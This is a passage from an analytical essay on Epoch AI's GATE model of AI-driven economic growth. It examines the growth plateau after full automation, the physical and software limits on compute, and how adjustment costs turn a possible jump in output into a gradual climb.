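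$$2^{0.65}\times1.3^{0.35}=1.57\times1.10=1.72$$

which is growth of 72%. With no new capital, growth would be 57%, and with twice as much capital it would be 100%. It makes no difference to this sum whether AI labour doubles because the economy has twice as many chips or because better algorithms halve the compute each digital worker needs.

Output grows more slowly while people still supply much of the labour. If there are as many composite digital workers as people, and each person counts as one composite worker, doubling the number of digital workers raises total labour by only 50% and output by about 43% (calculation).

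The economy could not usefully repeat the year of 72% growth for long. After five such years, there would be 32 times as much AI labour but only 3.7 times as much ordinary capital, and output would be 15 times as high (calculation). Each dollar of ordinary capital would then produce four times as much as before. Factories would have become much better investments relative to data centres, so the planner would move money from computing to ordinary capital until the two grew at the same pace.

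### Why growth levels off

That common pace is AK growth, and a few lines of algebra show why it stays constant. Let *X* be the value, at current prices, of the computing hardware that runs AI, and let *p* be the hardware cost of one composite digital worker. Leaving out human workers, effective labour is *X*/*p*, so

$$Y=A\left(\frac{X}{p}\right)^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

Now let *W* be the total of both kinds of capital, *X* + *K*, and let *x* be the share of it that consists of computing hardware. Then

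$$Y=\left[A\,p^{-0.65}\,x^{0.65}(1-x)^{0.35}\right]W=B\,W$$

Output is a fixed multiple of total capital. If the planner invests a share *s* of output, and capital wears out at an average rate *d*, then total capital grows at the rate

$$g=sB-d$$

and output grows with it. The size of the economy doesn't appear in this formula. With the same *s* and *B*, an economy with a thousand times as much capital grows exactly as fast. (Textbooks write the relationship as *Y* = *AK*, with *K* standing for all capital, which is where the name comes from.)

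With a fixed workforce, *B* would fall as capital built up, and ten times as much capital would produce only 22% as much per dollar (calculation). The *GATE* paper calls the shift away from this "gradual convergence to AK-style dynamics". The shift is gradual because human workers still matter for some time after AI can do everything.

Economic history helps explain why growth in GATE doesn't speed up forever. Open Philanthropy argues in a report on explosive growth that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people as well as more capital and better technology. Returns to these three together were increasing, so growth accelerated. In the late nineteenth century, richer societies stopped turning extra output into larger families, and the growth rate levelled off. Full automation in GATE restores the link between output and labour, because output buys digital workers,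 but not the link between output and general technology, since *A* is constant. Returns to labour and capital are constant, so growth is steady instead of accelerating again. The *GATE* paper notes that growth could keep rising if non-AI technology also improved as the economy grew.

Growth rises for a time after full automation before it levels off. *B* rises whenever *p* falls, and *p* falls as long as chips and algorithms improve. Between 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP of training, *p* also falls because better-trained AI needs less runtime compute. GATE puts upper limits on both chips and algorithms, so *p* must eventually stop falling, and growth then stops rising. The plateau depends on constant returns and on being able to produce more of every input, not on how strongly tasks complement one another or on the particular exponents.

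### How high the plateau is

The planner will accept fast growth only if investment earns enough to make up for the lower value of an extra dollar to people who will be richer later. Maximising lifetime utility gives a simple rule for the return *r*:

$$r=\beta+\eta\,g_c$$

Here β is the discount rate of 5%, η is 1.45, and *g<sub>c</sub>* is the growth rate of consumption per person. For consumption per person to grow at 30% a year, the return must be 0.05 + 1.45 × 0.30, or about 48%. At ordinary growth of about 3%, the required return is about 9%. These rates compound continuously. GATE uses one-year steps, and in annual terms, growth of exactly 30% from one year to the next requires a return of about 54% (calculation).

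In an ordinary economy, returns that high would soon disappear as people invested more. AK growth keeps them high. At first, digital labour might earn even more than it does later on. Using the capital and output of the simulated 2025, one more composite digital worker would add about $15,000 of output a year. With AI trained to 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP, that worker would need about $4,800 of hardware at 2025 prices (calculations). As digital workers become more plentiful relative to ordinary machines, each one adds less. The return falls until a dollar earns the same in either kind of capital:

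$$r=0.65\,\frac{Y}{X}-0.30=0.35\,\frac{Y}{K}-0.065$$

The 0.30 and 0.065 are the shares of computing hardware and ordinary capital that wear out each year. Combining this with the production function gives the return for any value of *p*, and the planner's rule then gives the growth rate. The results below are calculated using continuous rates and constant prices. They leave out adjustment costs, which make actual growth slower.

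| Hardware cost of a composite digital worker | Return on investment | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | 9% | 3% |
| $7,100 | 48% | 30% |
| $4,800 | 68% | 44% |
| $480 | 378% | 257% |

Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if digital workers are also cheap. At $28,000 each, they would support only the world's current growth rate, and at higher prices AK growth would be slower.

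GATE's default value of $4,800 is below this threshold, but the margin is small compared with Epoch's uncertainty. If the hardest task needs a hundred times more runtime compute than Epoch assumes, a composite digital worker costs $290,000 at 2025 prices, and an economy that relied on such workers would shrink. Computing would have to become about ten times cheaper to support 3% growth and about 40 times cheaper to support 30% (calculation). Both reductions are well within GATE's limits on chips and algorithms, so a high runtime requirement would probably delay fast growth in the model but not prevent it.

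The bottom row shows the opposite problem. If computing becomes only ten times cheaper than in 2025, the economy becomes thirteen times larger in a year according to the formula. Nobody could build data centres and factories that fast. Adjustment costs prevent this in GATE, so they strongly affect the height of the plateau, and no short calculation can find that height.

Very fast growth also requires households to save a large share of output. In the $4,800 case, the planner would put about 72% of output into capital and leave 28% for consumption (calculation). The world currently saves about 27% of its output, according to the figure Epoch used to estimate the capital stock. The planner accepts this because consumption doubles about every 19 months, but it is far from obvious that real people would accept it.

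### What Epoch has published

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a number for growth after full automation. Its figure of 2 to 20 times the historical average covers the period of automation, and the GATE A figures by share of tasks end before reaching a plateau. An illustrative chart in the *GATE* paper shows consumption growth, but its caption gives no rates. Epoch AI's documentation explains that production accelerates when labour and capital grow together, but doesn't give a growth rate for the years that follow. Anyone who wants a figure has to read it off the curves in the interactive version, where Epoch AI considers the numbers unreliable.

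The case for a plateau is therefore mostly theoretical. The paper's conclusion says that models relying only on accumulating inputs often predict a plateau after full automation, and proposes adding research outside AI to the model to test whether the plateau remains.

Other models of full automation give much lower growth. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a scenario in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second. RAND calls its results an upper bound on the possible economic benefits. The 3.8 points are a difference between scenarios, not a growth rate, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's figures, but adding them to recent growth of about 3% gives less than 7%, near the bottom of GATE's range.

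Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thought that it left out too much that would raise growth. He objected that its treatment of software research, and of how much AI could speed up research and chip production, effectively ignored superhuman performance. In the equations above, AI much better than people at research would make *p* fall faster, and growth would rise further before levelling off. If the AI also improved technology in general, *A* would rise and growth might not level off at all.

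Even within GATE, the plateau lasts only while the economy can keep adding compute. Once algorithms have reached their limit, the number of digital workers stops growing if the stock of compute does. Labour is then fixed again, each new machine adds less output than the one before, and growth slows as it does in an economy without AI.

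## Tracking compute until it reaches its limits

GATE's economy can add effective compute by buying more hardware, designing better hardware or writing better software. Epoch limited how efficient hardware and software can become, and capped total computing because computers give off heat. With the default values, the digital workforce stops growing when it can do about 100 billion times as much work as the human labour force of 2025.

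### Three sources of compute

With *S* for software efficiency, effective compute *C* is

$$C=\tilde Q\,S$$

Here *Q̃* is the computation that the world's machines can do in a year once heat is taken into account. Heat hardly matters until very late, so for most of a simulation *Q̃* is almost the same as the full stock of computing power, *Q*. That stock changes according to

$$\dot Q=H\,I_q-0.30\,Q$$

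*I<sub>q</sub>* is spending on new hardware, excluding the extra cost of expanding quickly, and *H* is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar of new hardware supplies. At the starting efficiency of 10<sup>18</sup>, $1 trillion adds 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP per year. Better chips do not improve hardware that is already installed, but about two-thirds of that hardware wears out within three years, so newer designs soon make up most of the stock.

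At the start, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5% a year and software efficiency by 70%. A fixed budget therefore buys about 2.2 times as much effective compute each year, or about ten times as much every three years (calculation). Epoch based these rates on doubling times of 2.5 years for hardware and 16 months for software. It seems to have converted the two doubling times differently, since 27.5% is a continuously compounded rate and 70% is an annual one, but the difference is small.

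The starting stock is harder to make sense of, because the initial 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year for running AI would cost only $10 billion at the starting price, while Epoch AI puts spending on new computing hardware at about $200 billion a year. Epoch AI says in its documentation that it found estimates of 10<sup>29</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> for the world's stock and lowered them by about a factor of ten because AI developers could not in practice use all of it. Even if the starting stock is ten times too low, the error is small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the starting stock and the heat limit.

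### What research spending buys

For progress in chips and algorithms, *GATE* adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H}=\theta_H\,H^{-\phi_H}\,I_H^{\lambda_H}\,\Lambda_H,\qquad \frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta_S\,S^{-\phi_S}\,I_S^{\lambda_S}\,\Lambda_S$$

The left-hand sides are the growth rates of hardware and software efficiency. *I<sub>H</sub>* and *I<sub>S</sub>* are yearly research spending. Epoch chose the constants θ to reproduce the starting growth rates.

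The exponent λ represents diminishing returns to spending. At the default of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only a tenth, and doubling the growth rate takes about 140 times the budget (calculation). Epoch got 0.14 by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 comes from a study of how the chess program Stockfish improved as people put more work into it. The 0.35 adjusts for the part of any extra money that goes to paying higher prices for the same research.

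The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Epoch's documentation implies a φ of 0.112 for software, so each tenfold improvement in software cuts the rate of further improvement by 23%. The paper gives 0.32, which cuts it by 52% (calculations).

The last factor, Λ, slows progress near a ceiling:

$$\Lambda_S=\frac{\log S^{\max}-\log S}{\log S^{\max}-\log S(0)}$$

It starts at 1 and falls to 0 as efficiency approaches its maximum. With a software ceiling of 10<sup>4</sup>, it is 0.5 once software is 100 times more efficient and 0.25 once it is 1,000 times more efficient. Epoch gives no evidence that progress would slow in this way, and the choice affects growth long before software gets near the ceiling.

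With the default values filled in and *I<sub>S</sub>* in billions of dollars, the software equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=0.70\times\left(\frac{I_S}{5}\right)^{0.14}\times S^{-\phi_S}\times\left(1-\frac{\log_{10}S}{4}\right)$$

If the world raises spending on software research from $5 billion to $5 trillion a year, growth initially rises by a factor of 1,000<sup>0.14</sup>, or 2.6, from 70% to 184% a year. The table shows how growth changes as software improves (calculations).

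| Software efficiency | $5 billion a year, φ = 0.112 | $5 trillion a year, φ = 0.112 | $5 billion a year, φ = 0.32 | $5 trillion a year, φ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 184% | 70% | 184% |
| 10 | 41% | 107% | 25% | 66% |
| 100 | 21% | 55% | 8% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 21% | 2% | 5% |

Once software is 100 times better, a budget of $5 trillion a year produces growth of only 21% a year with the paper's φ, or 55% with the documentation's. But the larger budget still gets software to that point sooner. With the documentation's φ and continuous compounding, it takes just under five years, compared with about 12 years at $5 billion a year (calculation).

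The starting budget of $5 billion is a rough guess. Epoch got it by multiplying 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each, a low figure for people who build leading AI systems. If the world already spends $50 billion, $5 trillion is only a hundredfold increase, and initial growth rises to 133% instead of 184% (calculation).

Hardware research starts from a much larger base, about $100 billion a year. Raising spending to $1 trillion lifts growth in hardware efficiency from 27.5% to 38%. Once chips are 100 times better, the same $1 trillion produces growth of about 20% (calculated with the documentation's φ of 0.027). Nearly all of that slowdown comes from hardware efficiency approaching its ceiling. Epoch took its low φ from Tom Davidson's estimate that, between 2006 and 2022, the computation a dollar buys grew 5.2 times as fast as research inputs. That estimate rests on only 16 years of data on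 graphics chips.

Money is the only research input in these equations, so digital workers speed up research only by making the world richer. More capable AI does not increase the research that a given budget produces, although Epoch AI has elsewhere called very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "actually quite plausible".

### Where the ceilings come from

The hardware ceiling is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. It comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who all later worked on GATE. CMOS is the standard technology for making chips. They estimated the efficiency limit in two ways, from the energy lost in a chip's wiring and from an account of the chip's main uses of energy. Combining the two estimates gave 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule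 at 4-bit precision, about 200 times what chips achieved at the time.

Epoch then assumed that the price of electricity would fall from 10 cents a kilowatt-hour to one cent. At that price, a dollar of electricity pays for roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> a year when spread over ten years. The calculation includes the cost of electricity but not of the chip, so it assumes that chips cost almost nothing to make.

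It also switches from 16-bit precision, used for the starting value based on Nvidia's H100 chip, to 4-bit precision for the ceiling. Epoch assumes that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy. The 100,000-fold improvement therefore combines a factor of about 200 from energy efficiency, 16 from lower precision, 10 from cheaper electricity and about 3 from other differences, mostly ignoring the price of the chips (calculation). At constant precision, the improvement would be closer to 6,000-fold. AI developers do use lower precision, so this gain may be real, but it depends partly on better algorithms, and GATE could be counting some of the same progress under software.

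The default software ceiling is 10<sup>4</sup>, although one heading in the paper gives 10<sup>5</sup>. There must be some limit, because many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, but Epoch calls the number highly speculative. One of its three arguments rests on the gap of 12 orders of magnitude between a human upbringing and AI training. Another uses a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke about how many parameters a model needs to fit data smoothly. Epoch applied the theorem to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that a leading image classifier could have been trained with about 10 orders of magnitude less compute.

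That second argument seems to contain a mistake. Epoch used ImageNet's 1,000 *categories* where the theorem requires the number of training examples, which is about 1.3 million. With that correction, the calculation gives 4.4 orders of magnitude instead of 10 (calculation). This is close to the default, but one rough calculation about image classifiers is weak evidence about AI that does every job.

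The default of four orders of magnitude comes from the third argument, an extrapolation. Algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and Epoch thought it more likely than not that they would improve by another four. That is a reasonable guess about how far progress will continue, but not a reason to expect it to stop there.

The heat limit is 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP a year. Epoch allowed computers to use about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules a year, which is 1% of the energy Earth gives off, and multiplied that by the most efficient chips' 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. That much energy is about 100 times what the world uses now. If Earth had to give off 1% more heat, its surface would warm by about 0.7°C before any climate feedbacks (calculation). Solar power would add less heat, since Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that panels would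 capture.

GATE applies this limit gradually:

$$\tilde Q=\frac{Q}{1+Q/C_L}$$

*C<sub>L</sub>* is the limit on usable computing capacity. When the hardware stock reaches *C<sub>L</sub>*, only half its capacity is usable, and reaching 90% of the limit takes a stock of nine times *C<sub>L</sub>*. The limit doesn't change with chip efficiency, although with 2023 chips the same energy would support only about 1/200 as much computing (calculation).

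### The largest possible digital workforce

With software at its ceiling and computing at the heat limit, the world has 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>42</sup>, eFLOP a year. Training has stopped by then, so all of this compute can run AI. A composite digital worker needs at least about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> eFLOP a year, so there is enough for about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> of them. That is roughly 10<sup>11</sup>, or 100 billion, for every human worker in 2025 (calculations).

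The limits therefore don't affect whether GATE's economy can automate work. According to Epoch's launch post for *GATE*, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. One year of computing at the limits would supply 200 million times the training compute that GATE requires for full automation (calculation).

If the digital workforce has just caught up with the human one and then grows by 30% a year, it reaches its maximum after about 97 years. At 100% a year, it takes 37 years (calculations). In the slower case, GATE's 80-year curves would end before the workforce reaches its maximum.

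The planner probably wouldn't need a century to reach the limit on compute. At the hardware ceiling, enough machines for 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP a year would cost $2 quadrillion, only 18 times world output in 2025. A dollar would buy the hardware for about 200,000 composite digital workers (calculations). With computing that cheap, the time research takes and the cost of expanding hardware quickly hold the economy back. AI labour could then grow much faster than output and reach its limit while ordinary capital was still catching up.

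### When AI labour stops growing

Near the heat limit, more machines add almost no usable compute, and once software reaches its ceiling, it can't get more out of existing machines. Ordinary capital is then the only input the planner can still increase. If capital grew by 30% in the first year after AI labour stopped growing, output would grow by just under 10% (calculation), and growth would keep falling after that.

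Under the planner's rule for returns, the required return falls from about 48% when growth is 30% a year to about 5% once growth stops, and capital accumulates until the actual return falls that far. If capital had kept up with AI labour during the plateau, it would rise about twelvefold after labour stopped growing, but output would rise only by a factor of about 2.4 (calculation). If capital had fallen behind, it would have further to rise, and growth would fade more slowly.

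Output in the final state is about 100 billion times its 2025 level and no longer grows. The human population still increases by 0.25% a year, so output per person slowly falls. The human workforce would also grow, but it would do so little of the work that it would take about 10,000 years at this rate to match the digital workforce (calculations). This picture of the distant future is unrealistic. It follows from holding general technology constant, so that an economy with 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> digital workers never finds a better way to use its machines.

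### How far the ceilings could move

Epoch's ranges for these limits are very wide. The lowest heat limit assumes that computing uses as much energy as the whole world uses today, with chips well short of the expected limit. The highest assumes that it can use all the energy Earth gives off. The software ceiling ranges from 50 to 10<sup>8</sup> in the paper and from 100 to 10<sup>12</sup> in the documentation. In the table, the runtime compute of a composite digital worker stays at its default (calculations).

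| Values used | Heat limit (FLOP a year) | Software ceiling | Digital workforce as a multiple of the 2025 labour force | Years to get there at 30% growth | Years at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the paper | 8.6 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 50 | 250,000 | 47 | 18 |
| Default | 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 97 | 37 |
| Highest in the paper | 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 162 | 61 |
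| Highest in the documentation | 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 197 | 75 |

The final workforce varies by 17 orders of magnitude, but the time to reach it varies only about fourfold, because at a steady growth rate each tenfold increase takes the same number of years. At 30% a year, a limit ten times higher adds about nine years. The growth rate therefore affects how long growth lasts at least as much as the exact limits do.

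The software ceiling also affects growth much earlier, through the factor Λ. When software is 100 times better and research spending is $5 trillion a year, a ceiling of 10<sup>4</sup> allows growth of 55% a year, while a ceiling of 10<sup>12</sup> allows 92%. With a ceiling of 100, progress has already stopped. These results are calculated with the documentation's φ. This makes the software ceiling, the least certain of the three limits, the most likely to matter in the first decades after full automation.

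*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, estimates the room for improvement in software, chips and energy. For software, it starts from a future model trained on 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs in 30 years. It adds another four to ten orders for improvements on the brain, such as better learning material and algorithms free of biological constraints. The midpoint of the total is about 12 orders of magnitude, compared with GATE's default of four. Epoch's brain comparison also gives 12, but by a different method, so the match is mostly a coincidence. Still, both estimates suggest that GATE's default is low if the only limits are physical.

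Forethought's figure for today's type of chip, about two orders of magnitude, comes from the same Epoch estimate that GATE uses, so it is not independent support. The note also considers chips near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. At about ten erased bits per operation, such chips could perform 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, some 6,000 times GATE's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. If both the better chips and the 12 orders of magnitude in software could be achieved, the final workforce would be about 600 billion times larger than GATE's, and growth of 30% a year could continue for another century (calculation).

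Forethought's and Epoch's energy estimates are fairly close. Forethought thinks solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now, and that AI might get 10% to 30% of electricity. If AI got the same share of total energy, it would have three to nine times what Epoch allows (calculation). Solar power in space could in principle add another nine orders of magnitude. These are physical limits, and Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

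AI labour would also have a lot of room to grow under much less ambitious assumptions. Suppose chips never improve on the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule that Forethought gives for 2025, and computing gets only a tenth of the energy the world uses now. There would still be enough compute for 290,000 composite digital workers per human worker if software reached GATE's ceiling, but only 29 if software didn't improve at all (calculations). If energy stays scarce, whether AI labour can grow for decades therefore depends much more on progress in software or chips.

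GATE's long run may be weakest in its treatment of energy use outside computing. The heat limit doesn't apply to factories, vehicles or buildings, and the planner can go on building them forever. At today's energy use per dollar, an economy 100 times larger would need 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules a year for ordinary production, as much as Epoch allows for all computing. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that size in under 18 years, and after 35 years it would need as much energy as the whole Earth gives off. For output to grow 100 billionfold on 100 times today's energy, each dollar of output would have to use a billionth of the energy it uses now (calculations). Energy use per dollar would probably fall a lot, but a billionfold fall is hard to believe. Unless much of the economy moved into space, ordinary production would probably run short of energy, or overheat the planet, long before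 computing reached GATE's limit.

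## Explaining why output accelerates over years and does not jump

The planner in GATE can change its spending immediately, but output depends on what the economy has already built. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in the first year of the default run. The world's chips, factories and trained AI models are still almost the same as the year before, so output hardly changes. The launch post for *GATE* also describes heavy investment well before AI produces much of value.

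Economists call spending a flow, which can rise from nothing to any affordable amount in a day, and machines a stock, which changes only as machines are added or wear out. GATE's stocks are computing hardware, ordinary capital, the training total, and the efficiency of chips and software. Even a drastic change in spending changes these stocks slowly at first. If the planner stopped all investment in ordinary capital for a year to pay for chips, that capital would shrink by 6.5% and output by only about 2.3% (calculation).

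In the default run, spending can change immediately, and so can the tasks human workers do and the planner's split of compute between training and running AI. If training took half of all compute and then stopped, the digital workforce would double immediately. That could raise output by up to 57% in an economy where digital workers do nearly all the work (calculation), so GATE does allow one fairly abrupt rise.

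### What it costs to add chips quickly

GATE's main brake on the stock of chips is the adjustment cost. Let *x* be the computing power added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. The formula in the *GATE* paper then makes the average cost of each new unit, compared with its plain price,

$$\frac{(1+a_Q x)^{\chi}-1}{\chi\,a_Q\,x}$$

By default, the timescale *a<sub>Q</sub>* is two years and the exponent χ is 4. Adding as much computing power as already exists makes *x* equal to 1, so the formula gives (3<sup>4</sup> − 1)/8, or 10, and the new hardware costs ten times its plain price. The table compares this with ordinary capital, whose formula raises costs much less steeply (calculations).

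| Amount added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost of computing hardware, as a multiple of the plain price | Cost of ordinary capital, as a multiple of the plain price |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 300% | 100 | 2.5 |
| 545% | 460 | 3.7 |

Computing hardware wears out at 30% a year, so the planner pays more than twice the base price for new hardware just to keep the stock from shrinking.

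The last row is roughly what $25 trillion buys if all of it goes to hardware. GATE's starting stock of chips is worth $10 billion at the plain price. Spending $200 billion, Epoch's estimate of actual yearly investment, adds about 1.3 times that stock in the first year, and the planner's $25 trillion adds about 5.4 times (calculation). The planner therefore gets about four times as many new chips for 125 times the money.

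These numbers depend heavily on the starting stock, which may be ten times too low. With a stock ten times larger, $200 billion would add 52% and $25 trillion would add 284% (calculation). GATE may also count part of the cost twice, because its plain price comes from what buyers paid for Nvidia's H100, which presumably already included a premium for scarcity. At that price, $200 billion would buy 20 times the starting stock, but under the formula it would buy only 1.3 times.

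The formula penalises extra *computation*, regardless of how many chips provide it. Suppose a new design doubles the computation each dollar of hardware supplies. A factory could then produce twice the computing power without expanding, but GATE treats this as a faster expansion of the stock and penalises it. In the first-year example, doubling chip efficiency would raise the computing power that $25 trillion adds by only 21% (calculation). The penalty does not apply to software, so doubling software efficiency doubles effective compute.

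### Ordinary capital

For buildings and ordinary machines, the total cost *I<sub>K</sub>* of adding an amount *I<sub>k</sub>* to a stock *K* is

$$I_K=I_k+\frac{a_K I_k^2}{2K}$$

with *a<sub>K</sub>* equal to one year. The paper's parameter table explains that if the economy invests 100% of its current stock in a year, "around 70% of the investment is lost to adjustment costs". The formula gives nearly the opposite. Setting *I<sub>K</sub>* equal to *K* and solving gives *I<sub>k</sub>* = (√3 − 1)*K*, or 0.73*K*, so the economy keeps 73% of the investment and loses 27% (calculation). The table probably has "lost" where it should have "kept".

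The paper repeats the explanation for computing hardware, with a timescale of one year and costs that grow quadratically. With those settings, the hardware formula becomes the same as the one for ordinary capital, so the loss is again 27%. With the actual defaults of two years and an exponent of 4, the economy would lose 63% (calculation). The error affects only the explanation if Epoch's program uses the published formulas.

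Ordinary capital can't jump because the economy doesn't produce enough in a year to multiply it. Adjustment costs hardly restrain it at the start. The world has about $450 trillion of ordinary capital and produces $110 trillion a year. If the planner invested a whole year's output in ordinary capital, it would lose only 10% to adjustment costs, and the stock would grow by 22% before depreciation (calculation).

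### Removing the brakes one at a time

To test whether GATE derives its gradual path or assumes it, the next table shows the effect of removing the adjustment cost on chips, one of the things that slow growth in the model. The figures are calculated in yearly steps from the published equations, assuming that the planner spends $25 trillion a year on hardware and uses all compute for training. Chips and software keep improving at their starting rates of 27.5% and 70% a year. In a full run, higher research spending would raise those rates, and they would fall as chips and software approached their ceilings.

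| End of year | Tasks AI can do, with adjustment costs | Tasks AI can do, without adjustment costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 61% |
| 2 | 35% | 70% |
| 3 | 46% | 77% |
| 5 | 65% | 89% |
| 7 | 81% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Without adjustment costs, the share of tasks AI can do jumps from 10% to 61% in a single year, and the ceiling on output rises to about four times the simulated 2025 level (calculation). Output would stay below that ceiling until the planner had enough compute to run the AI, but it could still rise very abruptly. The adjustment cost therefore turns an early jump into a climb. Epoch included this cost to represent real bottlenecks, so the absence of an early jump isn't independent evidence that those bottlenecks will hold.

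Full automation takes about ten years with adjustment costs and still takes about seven without them. At 2025 prices, enough hardware to perform 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP in one year would cost $10 quadrillion, or about 90 times world output (calculation). The planner cannot pay that, so it has to wait for better chips and software and build up the training total over several years. This part of the delay follows from two inputs, the price of computing and the size of the training requirement. The training requirement is very uncertain, but Epoch did not choose either input to make the path smooth.

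The climb within each column is steady because Epoch assumes that the automated share rises with the logarithm of compute, so even explosive growth in compute produces fairly steady progress in automation. The *GATE* paper warns that a FLOP gap below the recommended range can make the automation schedule "jumpy", so the smoothness depends on the size of this gap.

In the extreme case, AI could do only 10% of tasks until training reached 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP, and could then do all of them. Output wouldn't jump immediately, because every newly possible task would need 100,000 times its minimum runtime compute. A world with 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP a year could run only about 20 million composite digital workers, compared with 3.6 billion human workers. But each further tenfold increase in training would allow 100 times as many digital workers with the same compute (calculations). Output would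 barely respond to AI for years and could then multiply within two or three years. GATE's decade of rising growth *before* full automation therefore depends on the assumed shape of the automation function.

The planner's concern for consumption does little to slow growth in the early years. If the planner ignored when people consume and put all $110 trillion of the first year's output into chips, the chip stock would grow by 8.1 times its starting size instead of 5.4 times (calculation). The difference is not larger because chips have already become so expensive at the margin.

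That concern has more effect after full automation. It works through η, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and a higher η leads the planner to choose slower growth. If computing were cheap enough for a composite digital worker to cost $480, steady growth would be about 60% a year with η at 1 (the lowest value GATE allows), 44% at the default of 1.45, and 16% at the maximum of 6. These figures include adjustment costs.

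The value of η has better support than most of GATE's other settings. Epoch started from a survey of 2,735 published estimates, in which the average for the United States implies a value of about 1.7. It chose a slightly lower number because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption. But the estimates come from economies growing by a few per cent a year, so they may be a poor guide to how people behave when their incomes double every 19 months.

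The last factor slowing growth is that new designs don't improve chips already in use. Ben Golub praised this feature as realistic in his review for Epoch AI, but it has little effect during a boom. After a year in which the planner adds 5.4 times the existing stock, new chips make up 89% of the total (calculation). Old chips slow progress much more in an economy that is only replacing what wears out.

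### How adjustment costs change the growth plateau

The steady growth rates given earlier for different costs of a digital worker left out adjustment costs. Including them requires solving for the growth rate at which both kinds of capital earn the planner's required return on their full cost. This must also account for how a larger stock makes later expansion cheaper. As before, the calculation uses continuous rates and constant prices and leaves out human workers.

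| Hardware cost of a composite digital worker | Steady growth without adjustment costs | Steady growth with adjustment costs |
|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | 3% | below zero |
| $7,100 | 30% | 5% |
| $4,800 | 44% | 9% |
| $480 | 257% | 44% |
| $4.80 | 5,500% | 200% |

With AI trained to 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP and computing at 2025 prices, steady growth is 9% a year, well below the threshold for explosive growth. For growth to reach 30%, a composite digital worker has to cost about $1,000 instead of $7,100 (calculation). The default cost at 2025 prices is $4,800, so the price of computing must fall to about a fifth of its 2025 level. At the starting rates of progress in chips and software, this takes about two years, so it probably happens long before full automation.

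Cheaper computing eventually outweighs the adjustment costs. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper than in 2025, output could still grow at a continuous rate of 200%, multiplying about sevenfold each year. In the simple ten-year calculation above, computing becomes about that cheap by the time AI can do every task. The height of GATE's plateau therefore depends on the price of computing and on steeply rising adjustment costs, neither of which is well known that far ahead.

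### What a yearly step can hide

GATE moves in one-year steps, so it would miss even a very large jump within a year. If output multiplied by 20 in three months and then stayed level, the yearly figures would look the same as if it had risen evenly over twelve months. The planner also can't respond to anything until the next year.

Yearly steps may also slow the growth of the chip stock. The adjustment cost depends on the size of the existing stock, so in continuous time, chips installed in January make it cheaper to add more in February. Spreading $25 trillion evenly over the first year would multiply the stock by about 22, whereas applying the formula once for the whole year multiplies it by about six. After five years, the stock is still about twice as large in continuous time if chips don't improve (calculations).

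The *GATE* paper says that different time steps produce similar results if they are short enough, but it doesn't publish the comparison. The claim is plausible for automation, even in the first year, because a 3.6-fold difference in compute changes the share of tasks AI can do by only about eight percentage points (calculation). But a one-year step looks too long for early spending and the early chip stock.

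The published curves are also less smooth than gradual acceleration would suggest. Golub found those in the interactive version "too jagged" and recommended smoothing them. Some of the year-to-year fluctuations may come from solver errors, so a small spike is weak evidence of a jump in the simulated economy.

### Evidence for the size of the frictions

Epoch took its two-year timescale for computing hardware from a study of how long it takes to build chip factories. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production. Averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia.

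That average leaves out the time spent obtaining permits and preparing to build, which would lengthen the timescale. It also leaves out expansions of existing factories, which large chipmakers often use to increase production. Including these expansions would probably shorten the timescale.

Build times also vary by location. VerWey found that the US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports newer figures of about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States from Exyte, a company that designs and builds such factories. These all fall within GATE's permitted range of one to four years, so two years is a reasonable average for a factory.

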